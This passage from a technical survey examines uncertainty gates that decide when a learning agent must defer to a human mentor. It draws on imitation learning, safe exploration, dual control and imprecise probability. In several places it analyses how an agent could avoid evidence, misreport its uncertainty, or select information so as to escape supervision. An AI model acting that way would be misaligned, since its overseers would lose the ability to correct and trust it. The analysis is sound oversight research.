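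*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of risk. A human takes over if the situation is novel, as measured by the ensemble's spread, or if the robot seems unlikely to finish its task. The human chooses how often they are willing to step in, and the system sets its thresholds to match. If the human chooses 1%, for example, the system picks out roughly the most novel 1% and the riskiest 1% of the situations the robot has visited. Because the thresholds change with the robot's experience, becoming less uncertain is not enough to free it from supervision.

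In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder.

| Who or what triggers a handover | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| Risk only | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| The human decides | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |

The robot with both tests received the most instruction, which probably explains some of its advantage. But the robot with only the risk test received nearly as much and, when working without help, did no better than the one with only the novelty test, so the timing of the help seems to matter too.

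### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Low disagreement shows only that the networks give the same answer. Suppose five networks learned to drive from recordings without any cyclists. When a cyclist appears, all five may recommend driving on. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the car does not ask for help, and if it learns only from answers to its questions, it gets no correction. A mistake that all the networks share can therefore last much longer than one they disagree about.

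Cohen and colleagues' learner has some protection because the true demonstrator model, if it starts in the learner's plausible set, probably stays there. An ensemble has no such guarantee, because it contains only the few policies that training happened to produce.

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) reports a failure of this kind with a four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls in a net. Under the rule from EnsembleDAgger, the robot took control early in training and moved wrongly. The spread of its ten networks' recommendations was below the threshold, and their average was close enough to the human's action to pass the other test. The human had to exaggerate their movements to regain control, and the sudden switches led to collisions with walls. The networks probably shared most of their layers, as they did in Kobayashi's simulations, which may have helped them agree before they had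 learned much.

CubeDAgger trains the networks to stay within a set distance of the expert's actions without all matching them exactly. It also blends the human's and the robot's actions instead of switching between them. After 30 minutes of training, the robot's policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Kobayashi abandoned the older method after a single trial because it was so tiring to supervise, so the comparison is informal. The new training term also affects the disagreement among the networks, which the older gate relied on. It makes the networks agree by making them more accurate in situations the expert has labelled, but elsewhere they could come to agree without becoming more accurate.

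A situation can be dangerous even when the robot is right to treat it as familiar. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which a robot may have done many times but which still leaves little room for error. Their risk test covers such cases. The random spot checks in Plaut and colleagues' algorithms help with mistakes that the models share, because the checks continue in familiar situations and will eventually produce a contrary answer. The discrepancy rule can catch a shared mistake at once, but only if the expert supplies an action for comparison, so the robot saves much less of the expert's labour.

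### Do language-model agents ask or investigate?

A language-model agent can usually get information from sources other than its user, for example by searching files, querying a database or trying a command. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks by where the missing information lay. It concerned the outside world, such as the state of a booking, in 89.1% of cases and the user's wishes in only 10.9%, so an agent that could only ask its user would often be asking the wrong source.

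Their system, PROUR, samples several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. It then splits the total uncertainty about that action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation.

The system asks the user when two readings of "a later flight" clearly call for different bookings, because all the uncertainty then comes from disagreement between the readings. It checks the facts with its tools when both readings leave the same two bookings equally likely, because the readings then agree and the uncertainty is within each one. It acts when both kinds of uncertainty are small.

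A small model completed 28.2% of tasks with this system, compared with 17.4% without it and 23.6% with the best earlier method. On average, it asked the user 2.2 times per task and made 4.8 separate checks of the facts. A version that could only check facts completed 30% of airline tasks but just 15.7% of retail tasks. These results show that choosing the right source helps, but because Li and colleagues built the choice into the system, they don't show which source an agent would choose for its own reasons.

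When models decide for themselves whether to ask for help, they differ widely in how often they do. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from office tasks and gave three models a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

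That is often too late. In separate runs on tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.40 to 0.78, while supplying it halfway through raised the chance only to 0.44. Details about which data to use remained useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find some of them by exploring. The researchers did not count how often models investigated instead of asking, so Gemini's silence could reflect investigation, guesswork or both.

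Some designs use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide when it must ask. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent to rate its uncertainty about the user's request from 0 to 1 and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a threshold. As with confidence-gated autonomy, an agent that had learned to avoid asking could misreport its uncertainty.

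Training can supply that dislike. For Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, the aim was to teach a controller when an agent should ask, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. At 1,036 decision points, they tried every permitted option from the same starting state and recorded what followed. The controller learned to choose the option with the highest value of

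chance of success − λ × cost of interaction − η × chance of a serious error,

where λ and η set the size of the two penalties. Here asking less can be rewarding in itself. Suppose asking raises the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.70, adds 0.4 to the cost of interaction and leaves the risk of a serious error unchanged. The controller should ask if λ is 0.1, since the question then costs 0.04, and should not if λ is 0.2. This gives it a reason to economize on questions, but it has no separate reason to want control, because the formula contains no term for who makes the decision.

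A direct test of that motive would let a model choose between asking and investigating, hold fixed the accuracy of each source and the resources it requires, and vary only whether the result could end the model's supervision. No such test has turned up. Tafveez's launch experiment comes closest because it varied whether evidence could block a model's plan, but its models had no mentor to ask.

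## Safe explorers and cautious controllers: evidence sought and evidence lost

Unlike the learners in the previous section, a rover on Mars usually can't ask a mentor, since it may have to travel 20 metres before it can get new instructions from Earth. It has to gather evidence through its own actions, and its uncertainty about what is safe limits which actions it can take.

Engineers have two established ways to build machines that hold back when uncertain. Safe explorers look for measurements that will allow them to do more, while cautious controllers act so weakly when uncertain that they may learn almost nothing.

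### Certifying new ground

Suppose a machine can choose any setting on a line, and a setting is safe if its safety margin is at least zero. The machine starts with two bounds: the margin at the origin is at least 1, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.6, the margin must then be at least 0.4. By the same reasoning, the machine can certify every setting from −1 to 1 as safe without trying it. If a measurement raises the lower bound at the origin to 1.5, the certified interval widens to run from −1.5 to 1.5.

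The gate here applies to each action separately. The machine may choose a setting only if the lowest plausible margin there is at least zero. No mentor takes over for the other settings, which stay off limits until new evidence shows that they meet this condition.

An *expander* is a certified setting where a good enough measurement would certify a new setting. Suppose the margin at the origin is initially known to be between 1 and 1.5. At a setting of 1 the margin could be anything from 0 to 2.5, so that setting is an expander. If the machine measures a margin of 0.8 there, it can go on to 1.8. If it measures 0, the certified interval stops growing on that side. The origin would not be an expander if the margin there were already known to be exactly 1, because measuring it again could not certify anything new.

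A typical safe explorer measures the most uncertain expander. In this example, the range of plausible margins is 0.5 wide at the origin and 2.5 wide at either end of the interval, so the explorer measures at one of the ends.

The certified interval is reliably safe only if the margin changes no faster than assumed. If the true margin at the origin is 1 but falls by 2 per unit of distance, it reaches zero at 0.5, and half of the certified interval is unsafe. The assumed limit also lets a safe explorer work without a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had to consider models in which an untried action led to disaster with no warning, and only the mentor could refute them. A safe explorer's designers rule out such models from the start by assuming that the margin shrinks gradually near danger, which provides some warning.

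### From SafeOpt to moving robots

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system while trying only settings it has certified as safe. SafeOpt assumes that it can switch directly between any two settings. But a robot has to travel between places, and it may reach a safe spot that it can't safely leave.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted the method to robots in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The robot visits a place only if it has certified paths there and back. The algorithm estimates safety margins with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to predict the value at an untried point, with a range of uncertainty.

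A proof shows that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe place. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, it certifies every place that an algorithm could safely reach with measurements of a given accuracy. The proof assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe, that there are finitely many places, that each move has a known and certain result, and that the designers know how smooth the safety function is.

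The algorithm also keeps the tightest bounds it has had so far at each place, so the certified region never shrinks. A measurement therefore cannot take away any of the explorer's options, and the explorer has no such motive to avoid one as the gated agent had in the earlier example, when it avoided a test just above its threshold.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation built from real elevation data for a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the patch included a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Over 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without expanders, which measured wherever it was most uncertain within the certified region, also stayed safe but explored only a small part of the safely reachable area. A version that did not check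 for a way back soon got stuck.

The expanders seem to account for most of the difference, though the test covered only one map. The rover used looser confidence bounds than the theorem requires. These bounds were meant to keep each step safe with high probability, but the small risks could add up over a long run. The rover also certified places from the latest estimates alone, so the certified region could shrink.

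### Exploring only where the task leads

SafeMDP keeps certifying distant ground even if the rover's destination is close by and already certified. In the terms used earlier, it explores to increase freedom whether or not that freedom has any value for the task.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an addition to algorithms that ignore safety. The underlying algorithm selects an action, which goes ahead if GoOSE has already certified it as safe. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at certified points that could help to show whether the action is safe. It continues until it certifies the action or determines that no safe measurement would allow it to do so. In the second case, it requests another action from the underlying algorithm.

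GoOSE keeps two maps. The pessimistic map contains everything it has certified as safe, and the optimistic map contains everything it might still be able to certify. The underlying algorithm may propose anything on the optimistic map, but the robot acts only within the pessimistic one.

GoOSE found a safe path to its goal with 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP on 800 artificial maps, and with 30% as many on maps of 16 sites on Mars. SafeMDP's worst-case guarantee still holds for GoOSE, because GoOSE will explore everything if a task requires it.

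*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the assumptions about movement, extending the guarantee to machines such as cars, which move continuously and cannot stop or turn at will. It also showed that the explorer can visit any certified point whose margin is still uncertain by more than a chosen amount, instead of having to visit the most uncertain point each time. This suits a vehicle that would otherwise have to keep crossing the map.

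*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for robots that skid or slip. A robot may go somewhere only if every place it could slip to on the way is also safe and it can get back to the region certified earlier with probability 1. The designers must know the probabilities of slipping. A guaranteed way back is too hard to compute in continuous spaces, so the method drops that requirement there. The robot should still be safe at every moment, but it could become stranded and leave its task unfinished.

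### When disagreement both attracts and forbids

The explorers described so far know how their actions move them and are unsure only about what is dangerous. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its learner starts with a set of plausible models of how its world works and a few policies it knows to be safe. Unsafe events carry a cost, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays below a limit in every plausible model.

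For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores its task and chooses the certified policy that leads to the situations where its models are most uncertain. The results narrow the plausible set, which lets it certify more policies. After these episodes, it pursues the task reward, still using only certified policies.

This learner therefore can't try a policy if even one plausible model predicts that it is unsafe, but it especially favors policies that all the models agree are safe and whose other effects they disagree about. In the version for large problems, disagreement among several neural networks determines both what the learner may try and what it is rewarded for exploring, so it has the weakness described in the previous section, that networks can agree and all be wrong.

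Under assumptions about smoothness and noise, As and colleagues prove that the learner stays safe throughout with high probability and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. In two simple simulations, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, it incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism, which trusted its average prediction, did incur safety costs but reached a higher reward.

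The guarantee does not apply to robots that learn from camera images. They first practiced for 200,000 steps without regard to safety, because a neural network with random initial weights has no information about what is dangerous. After that, they broke the safety limits much less often than robots trained by the other methods in the comparison.

The experiments also show why designers add a reward for exploring. In three navigation tasks where the robot earned nothing until it reached its goal, ActSafe did much better than a greedy version that pursued only the task reward. The greedy version gained nothing immediate from enlarging its safe set, even when the best policy lay outside it. A planner that looked far enough ahead and modeled its own gate would account for the later benefit of enlarging the set without a separate reward for exploring.

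A safe explorer seeks more freedom because its designers gave it that goal, and they also decide which experiments it may use to gain that freedom. The limits cover only the dangers the designers chose to measure. If a rover checks only slopes, its limits would not stop it from driving over a scientific instrument on its way to an informative hillside.

### Caution that stops learning

Adaptive control, an older field, studies controllers that estimate a system's properties while running it. Nothing forbids these controllers from taking large actions, but they may still avoid them when their estimates are uncertain.

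Consider a heater of unknown strength. The controller chooses an input u, and the output is the input times an unknown gain, plus random noise. The controller's estimate of the gain is m, with variance P, and it wants the output to equal a target w. The expected squared error of the next output is

(m × u − w)² + P × u² + variance of the noise.

The first term is the error the controller would make if its estimate were exactly right. The second comes from its uncertainty about the gain, and it grows with the input because the input multiplies any mistake in the estimate. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the *cautious* rule,

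u = m × w / (m² + P).

With an estimate of 1, a target of 1 and no uncertainty, the input is 1. If the estimate's variance is 4, the input falls to 0.2. The smaller input is sensible for a controller that optimizes only the next step. Leaving aside the noise, which no input can remove, the expected squared error is 4 for an input of 1, 0.8 for an input of 0.2, and 1 for no input.

But the input also determines how much the controller learns. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study this same system. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate after a measurement is P / (1 + P × u²), or equivalently

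1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + u².

The information gained is therefore the square of the input, so by choosing 0.2 instead of 1, the controller gains 1/25 as much. The larger input would have cut the variance from 4 to 0.8, while the smaller one cuts it only to about 3.45.

The problem gets much worse if the controller underestimates the gain. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 with a variance of 4, while the true gain is 1. The cautious input is about 0.025. On average, a single measurement moves the estimate towards the true gain by about 0.002, while noise moves it by about 0.1 in either direction. With an input of 1, a single measurement would raise the estimate to 0.82 on average.

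If the gain also drifts over time, the controller can become less certain of it. If drift added 0.1 to the variance at each step and the measurement removed only 0.01, the variance would rise to 4.09, and the next input would be smaller still unless the estimate happened to increase. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name used at least since Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). In the university lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems whose properties stay nearly constant, but not systems that change over time in general.

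A controller that has turned itself off could look like an agent that avoids evidence because it could lose control, since it keeps choosing actions that reveal almost nothing and remains uncertain. Offering to measure the gain exactly before the next step, with no penalty and no risky action required, can help distinguish the two. The controller would do better to accept, since knowing the gain would reduce its expected error from 0.8 to zero in the first example, while the agent that avoids evidence might refuse.

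### Planning further ahead

The cautious rule minimizes the error of the next step without accounting for what the controller might learn for later steps. In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of *dual control*, in which the controller chooses each input both for its immediate effect and for the information it will provide.

The planning horizon affects the choice. Suppose the controller again has an estimate of 1, a variance of 4 and a target of 1, and can measure the output only once, after the first step. It then applies the cautious rule to its new estimate for the rest of the run. The table gives the expected squared errors, again excluding the noise.

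| First input | Error in first step | Error in each later step | Total with 1 later step | Total with 5 later steps | Total with 20 later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 4.55 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.83 | 4.17 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 4.39 | 5.97 | 11.9 |

With one later step, the cautious input is the best of the three. With five, an input of 0.5 is better, and with twenty an input of 1 is best. The controller's beliefs and its measure of success are the same in every column. A larger first input is a *probe*, which accepts a larger error now in return for smaller ones later, and the longer the run, the more steps benefit. (A controller that could measure after every step would have less need for one big probe, because it could spread its learning out.)

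Finding the best plan means working backwards from the last step. At that step the cautious rule is optimal, because the controller can no longer use anything it learns. At earlier steps it has to consider every estimate and variance it might end up with. Ritschel explains that the solution has no general formula, and that the computation grows very quickly with the number of unknown quantities and the length of the horizon.

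Engineers therefore usually start from the cautious rule and add something to keep the controller learning. They can set a minimum size for the input, add a test signal to it, or cap the uncertainty. They can also reward the controller for information. One version rewards the factor by which a measurement reduces the variance, which in the example is 1 + 4u². The best input for the next step is then

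u = 1 / (1 + 4 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the weight on the reward. If ρ is 0, this is the cautious input of 0.2. A weight of 0.5 raises it to about 0.33, and a weight of 1 raises it to 1, the input the controller would choose if it were certain of the gain. The reward plays the same role as ActSafe's reward for uncertainty, but here no certified set limits the probes. An engineer who sets the weight too high gets a controller that disturbs the system for the sake of measuring it.

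### When a probe is worth its cost

In the heater example with a constant gain, a probe is always worthwhile if the run is long enough, because what the controller learns stays true. If the unknown quantity keeps changing, the controller has to keep probing for new information.

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues studied a case like this in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (October 2026). The controller tries to keep a randomly changing quantity near zero but can't observe it directly. Each measurement equals the quantity times the controller's action, plus noise, so an action of zero produces only noise.

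They mainly consider a controller that treats its estimate as exact. When the estimate is close to zero, this controller calculates that little correction is needed, so it acts weakly and gets a poor measurement, which tends to keep the estimate close to zero. The result resembles turn-off, but it happens because the controller ignores its uncertainty, whereas a cautious controller acts weakly to allow for it.

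Maynard-Zhang and colleagues compare controllers that use measurements with a plan that fixes every action in advance and ignores all measurements. The outcome depends on a number q, which measures how strongly the information from a controller's ordinary actions affects its next estimate. When q is low enough, any controller's total advantage over the fixed plan is limited, however long the run. In a middle range, a controller that probes occasionally gains an advantage that grows in proportion to the length of the run, while one that never probes gains only a limited amount. When q is high, ordinary actions provide enough information by themselves.

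The middle range can be wide. Suppose a disturbance shrinks by 10% per step if the controller does nothing, and by half if it responds correctly. By their formulas, occasional probing gives a growing advantage whenever q is above about 0.13. The advantage of never probing stays limited as long as q is below 0.75, and is proven to grow only when q is above about 3.3. The probing controller in the proof adds a fixed push when its estimate is near zero, its uncertainty is near the maximum and it has not probed recently.

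A longer horizon therefore does not always justify probing. When information goes out of date quickly, a longer horizon has more steps that could benefit but also needs more probes, and each probe may worsen control more than its information improves it. These results cover only systems with one unknown quantity and one input, where the controller already knows the rules by which the system changes.

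Wang and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, show that the value of a probe depends on how future costs vary with the controller's beliefs. In the heater system, suppose the expected future cost is m² + λ × P, where m and P are the estimate and variance after the next measurement. Any reduction in variance from the measurement raises the expected value of m² by the same amount, because the estimate moves with the result. When λ is 1, the two effects cancel, and the controller has no reason to probe or to avoid probing. It chooses larger inputs to learn more when λ is 2, and smaller ones to learn less when λ is 0.5.

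In another of their examples, the future cost is the amount by which the variance exceeds a limit, or zero if the variance is below it. A controller with this cost has a reason to learn only until the variance falls to the limit.

Wang and colleagues chose these future costs as illustrations rather than deriving them from complete control problems. This matters most when the controller prefers to learn less. Good's theorem rules out that preference for a controller that will later choose freely and well, so a future cost that penalizes information would need another source, such as a gate that restricts the controller's later inputs or a poor approximation of the future.

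## Agents with sets of probabilities: when evidence widens disagreement

The heater controller had a single estimate of the gain, and each measurement made that estimate more certain. Some agents have a set of probability functions instead of just one. They treat every function in the set as a live possibility and give none more weight than another. Statisticians use such sets to check whether a conclusion depends on a prior they cannot justify, and many philosophers think that rational beliefs can be this imprecise when evidence is scarce. For these agents, some observations increase the disagreement within the set no matter what the result is.

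### Two fair tosses

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give an example in which someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair, but the agent knows nothing about how the two are linked. The probability c that the second toss matches the first could be anything from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The agent's set contains one model for each value of c.

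Before the first toss, every model assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the second toss. If the agent then sees the first toss land heads, each model's probability becomes c, and if it sees tails, 1 − c. In both cases the set of probabilities now ranges from 0 to 1. This is *dilation*, in which evidence widens the range of probabilities for an event whatever the evidence turns out to be.

In each model, the expected posterior still equals the prior, because the average of c and 1 − c is 1/2. But this rule applies to each model separately and does not limit how far apart the models can move. An agent with a single credence can never be sure that a test will lower it, whereas this agent can be sure that looking will make its models disagree.

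Suppose a bet on the second toss costs 0.4 and pays 1 if it lands heads. Before the first toss, the bet has an expected value of 0.1 in every model. After the agent sees that toss, the bet's expected value in the worst model is −0.4, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule refuses it and gets nothing. If the agent foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the first toss.

This can happen even if the agent knows something about the link. If it knew that c was between 0.39 and 0.61, it would still refuse the bet after looking, because the lowest probability of heads would be 0.39. If c were between 0.41 and 0.59, it would bet whatever it saw, and looking would do no harm. The agent would always want to see the second toss before betting on it, since it could then bet only if the toss landed heads, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in every model.

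If a gate lets the agent act only when all its models recommend the same action, the agent is free to act before it looks, because they all recommend the bet. Afterwards, the models that give heads a probability above 0.4 recommend betting and those that give it a probability below 0.4 recommend refusing, so the gate shuts and a mentor decides. Looking is certain to shut the gate here, whereas in the earlier example with a single credence of 0.92, a test only risked shutting it.

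How much the agent loses depends on the mentor. If the mentor refuses every doubtful bet, the agent loses the full 0.1. A mentor who sees the first toss and knows how the tosses are linked is worth at least 0.1 to the agent in every model, and 0.3 if the tosses always match or always differ. With that mentor, the agent has no reason to avoid looking.

Evidence can also be certain to end the disagreement. Suppose the agent knows that the second toss matches the first 90% of the time, but has no idea how likely the first is to land heads. Before it sees the first toss, its probabilities for heads on the second range from 0.1 to 0.9, so its models disagree about the bet. Afterwards they all give 0.9 if the first toss landed heads, or all give 0.1 if it landed tails, so the agent no longer has to defer. An agent that wanted to act for itself would therefore seek signals it knew how to interpret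 and avoid others.

### When dilation occurs

Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that dilation requires uncertainty about the direction of the link. If the agent knows that c is at least 0.7, the probability of heads on the second toss is between 0.7 and 1 if the first toss lands heads, and between 0 and 0.3 if it lands tails. The agent can then choose to bet only when the first toss lands heads, which is worth at least 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15, more than the 0.1 it would get without looking.

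Dilation is hard to rule out, however. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if an agent has a range of probabilities for even one event, and independent random devices with known odds are available, someone can construct another event that dilates. Suppose the agent's probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. Before the toss, the chance of winning is 1/2 in every model. After the toss, it ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, whichever way the coin landed. At a price of 0.4, the agent would take the bet before the toss and refuse it afterwards. Anyone who controls what such an agent sees could therefore use true information to make it defer.

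Without such coins, the shape of the set matters more than its size. Among sets built around a uniform distribution, those that limit the ratio between the highest and lowest probability density are immune to dilation, even when they are very wide. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects events that people care about, and they advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it. They mentioned two researchers who noticed dilation while studying an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

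In a comment on the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. The agent knew almost nothing about the link all along, but this ignorance did not affect its probability for the second toss alone. That seems right, and it means that a gate that only checks whether the models recommend the same next action will miss disagreements that happen to cancel out.

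### Planning before looking

An agent that will see the first toss can choose among four plans. The table gives the value of each plan in three of the models.

| Plan | Tosses never match | Tosses unrelated | Tosses always match | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the first toss shows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bet only after heads | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Bet only after tails | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
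| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan with the best worst case is to bet regardless of what the first toss shows. An agent that can commit to this plan neither gains nor loses by looking at the toss.

The agent may have difficulty keeping to the plan. Once the first toss has landed heads, the bet is certain to lose under the model in which the tosses never match. An agent that then applies the worst-case rule again abandons the plan. If it foresees that it will do so, it avoids looking. Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he would otherwise do when he hears the sirens. If the agent does not foresee its change of mind, it is willing to look but ends up with nothing. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would make this mistake, because it chooses a whole plan by its worst case but chooses again after every observation.

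Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, consider an agent that knows the probabilities of the outcomes it cares about but nothing about how a signal relates to them. They prove that if the agent's payoff depends only on its action and the outcome, no plan has a better worst case than ignoring the signal and taking the action that looked best without it.

Their example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and who then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor who ignores the address and always treats for flu is wrong 10% of the time in every model. A doctor who uses the address finds that the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever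 the address is. Under the worst-case rule, this doctor should choose a treatment at random, and will be wrong half the time.

This argument for ignoring the signal works only if the agent knows nothing about the link. A doctor who knew exactly how tuberculosis varied between neighbourhoods should use the address, and with partial knowledge the best plan depends on the details.

Grünwald and Halpern show that replacing the set with a single prior over the possible links can also lead to worse decisions for a while. In one of their examples, the signal is irrelevant, and one kind of wrong prediction is penalized 1.4 times as heavily as the other. After four earlier cases, an agent that started with a uniform prior does about 14% worse on average than one that ignores the signal, because it sometimes mistakes noise for a pattern. If the signal and the outcome had always matched, the same agent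 would have predicted perfectly, while the one that ignored the signal would have been wrong half the time. These results are consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns expected results under the agent's own prior, whereas Grünwald and Halpern calculate them under the true probabilities.

Iskandar's July 2026 theorem, that free information cannot hurt a worst-case agent that may ignore it, holds for any link. But it assumes the agent commits to a plan in advance, so it does not cover an agent that will decide again after seeing the information.

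Perfect information about the outcome is always safe for a worst-case agent that may respond to it freely, because the best response to each outcome is the same under every model. The information can even be worth more to the agent than it is under any single model. In an example from Iskandar, one action gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, a second action does the reverse, and the agent has no idea which state is likelier. Without information, either action has a worst case of −1. An agent that learns the state can guarantee itself 1, so the information is worth 2 to it. Under any single model, the information is worth at most 1, which is its value when the two states are equally likely. If the agent may choose its action by tossing a coin, it can guarantee itself 0 without information, and the information is worth only 1 to it. A worst-case agent can also avoid an ambiguous experiment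 that is harmless under every one of its models.

### The argument over free evidence

Bradley and Steele present the problem as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
- Rational agents may have sets of probabilities.
- Every plausible decision rule for such agents sometimes allows them to pay to avoid free evidence.

One response is to give up sets of probabilities. In a 2008 passage quoted in Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote that Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved prior was the only theory they knew of that never requires or permits paying not to see free data. They left open whether a theory of rational choice ought to meet this standard. Wasserman, however, found it unacceptable that an agent could accept a bet now while knowing that it would find the same bet unacceptable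 whatever it learned.

Another response is to blame the worst-case rule. According to Grünwald and Halpern, Seidenfeld saw the willingness to pay to avoid a signal as a sign that something is wrong with applying this rule after seeing the signal. Grünwald and Halpern also think it is better to ignore the signal, or to choose the plan with the best worst case before seeing it.

Bradley and Steele show how strange the worst-case agent's behaviour is by treating the set as a committee with one member for each model. In the two-toss example, the member who thinks the tosses always match would gain by looking if she controlled the bet, since she would bet only after heads. The member who thinks they never match would also gain, by betting only after tails. By Good's theorem, no member would lose by looking if she made the later decision herself, yet the committee pays not to look. Each member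 knows that the committee will decide by the worst case and refuse the bet whatever the toss shows, so they all agree to avoid the evidence.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better in every model. After the first toss, this rule permits both betting and refusing, so the agent cannot predict which it will do. In the model where the tosses always match, looking could be worth 0.3, 0.1, 0 or −0.2, depending on the later choices. Not looking is worth 0.1, within that range, so the rule permits both looking and not looking. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence. Each model's best response to the evidence is always among the choices the agent might make, and by Good's theorem that response is worth at least as much in that model as deciding without looking.

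They conclude that a good rule should never *require* an agent to avoid free evidence, though it may permit this. They also argue that no rule can do better. Any alternative to expected utility theory must either leave some pairs of options unranked, as the permissive rule does, or give up *independence*, the principle that an agent that prefers A to B should still prefer A when a chance event may replace either of them with the same third option. Rules that strongly violate independence sometimes require agents to pay to avoid evidence.

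The permissive rule also has odd results. In the two-toss example, it permits the agent to pay up to 0.3 to avoid looking, although the bet is worth only 0.1. After that payment the agent expects −0.2, which is no worse than the first member's expected value for looking and then choosing badly. Designers must also decide what a program should do when the rule permits both looking and not looking. They could tell it to look whenever the rule permits, but they would still have to decide what it should do when the models disagree afterwards.

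Some philosophers attribute the problem to how the agent's beliefs will change. In the two-toss example, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 while knowing that its probabilities will soon range from 0 to 1. An inquiry is *unreflective* if the agent's rule for updating fails even a weak requirement that its present beliefs fit with its expected later ones. These philosophers argue that evidence from such inquiries can harm an agent that judges each choice only by its beliefs at that moment. They propose a principle of rational choice that applies across time, which would make free evidence worth having again.

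In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) defends imprecise agents by separating how they choose from whom they trust. Suppose an agent can hand a choice between two options to its better-informed self, with one option as the default. The informed self departs from the default only if the other option looks better in every model. Molinari proves that if all of the agent's models give every possibility some chance, the agent never does worse, by its own assessment, under this arrangement than by taking the default. In this sense, the agent defers to its informed self even when its probabilities dilate.

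In the two-toss example, the informed self never definitely prefers to refuse the bet. If the default is to bet, an agent following Molinari's arrangement therefore bets whatever the first toss shows, which is worth 0.1. The loss from looking comes entirely from what the agent does when its models disagree. Under the worst-case rule it refuses, while under Molinari's arrangement it does what it would have done without looking. Molinari's result covers only choices between two options, and an agent that will use a different rule after looking may still pay to avoid evidence.

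### Sets that never narrow

An agent whose set contains one model for each value of c does not learn how the two tosses are linked, even if it can watch many pairs with the same unknown link before it has to bet. Suppose it sees 100 matching pairs in a row. An ordinary Bayesian learner would probably expect the next pair to match. But conditionalization updates each model in the agent's set separately and removes a model only if it gave the evidence a probability of zero. The model with c = 0.1 gave the 100 matches a tiny probability, but it stays in the set and still gives the next match a probability of 0.1. This failure to learn is called *belief inertia*.

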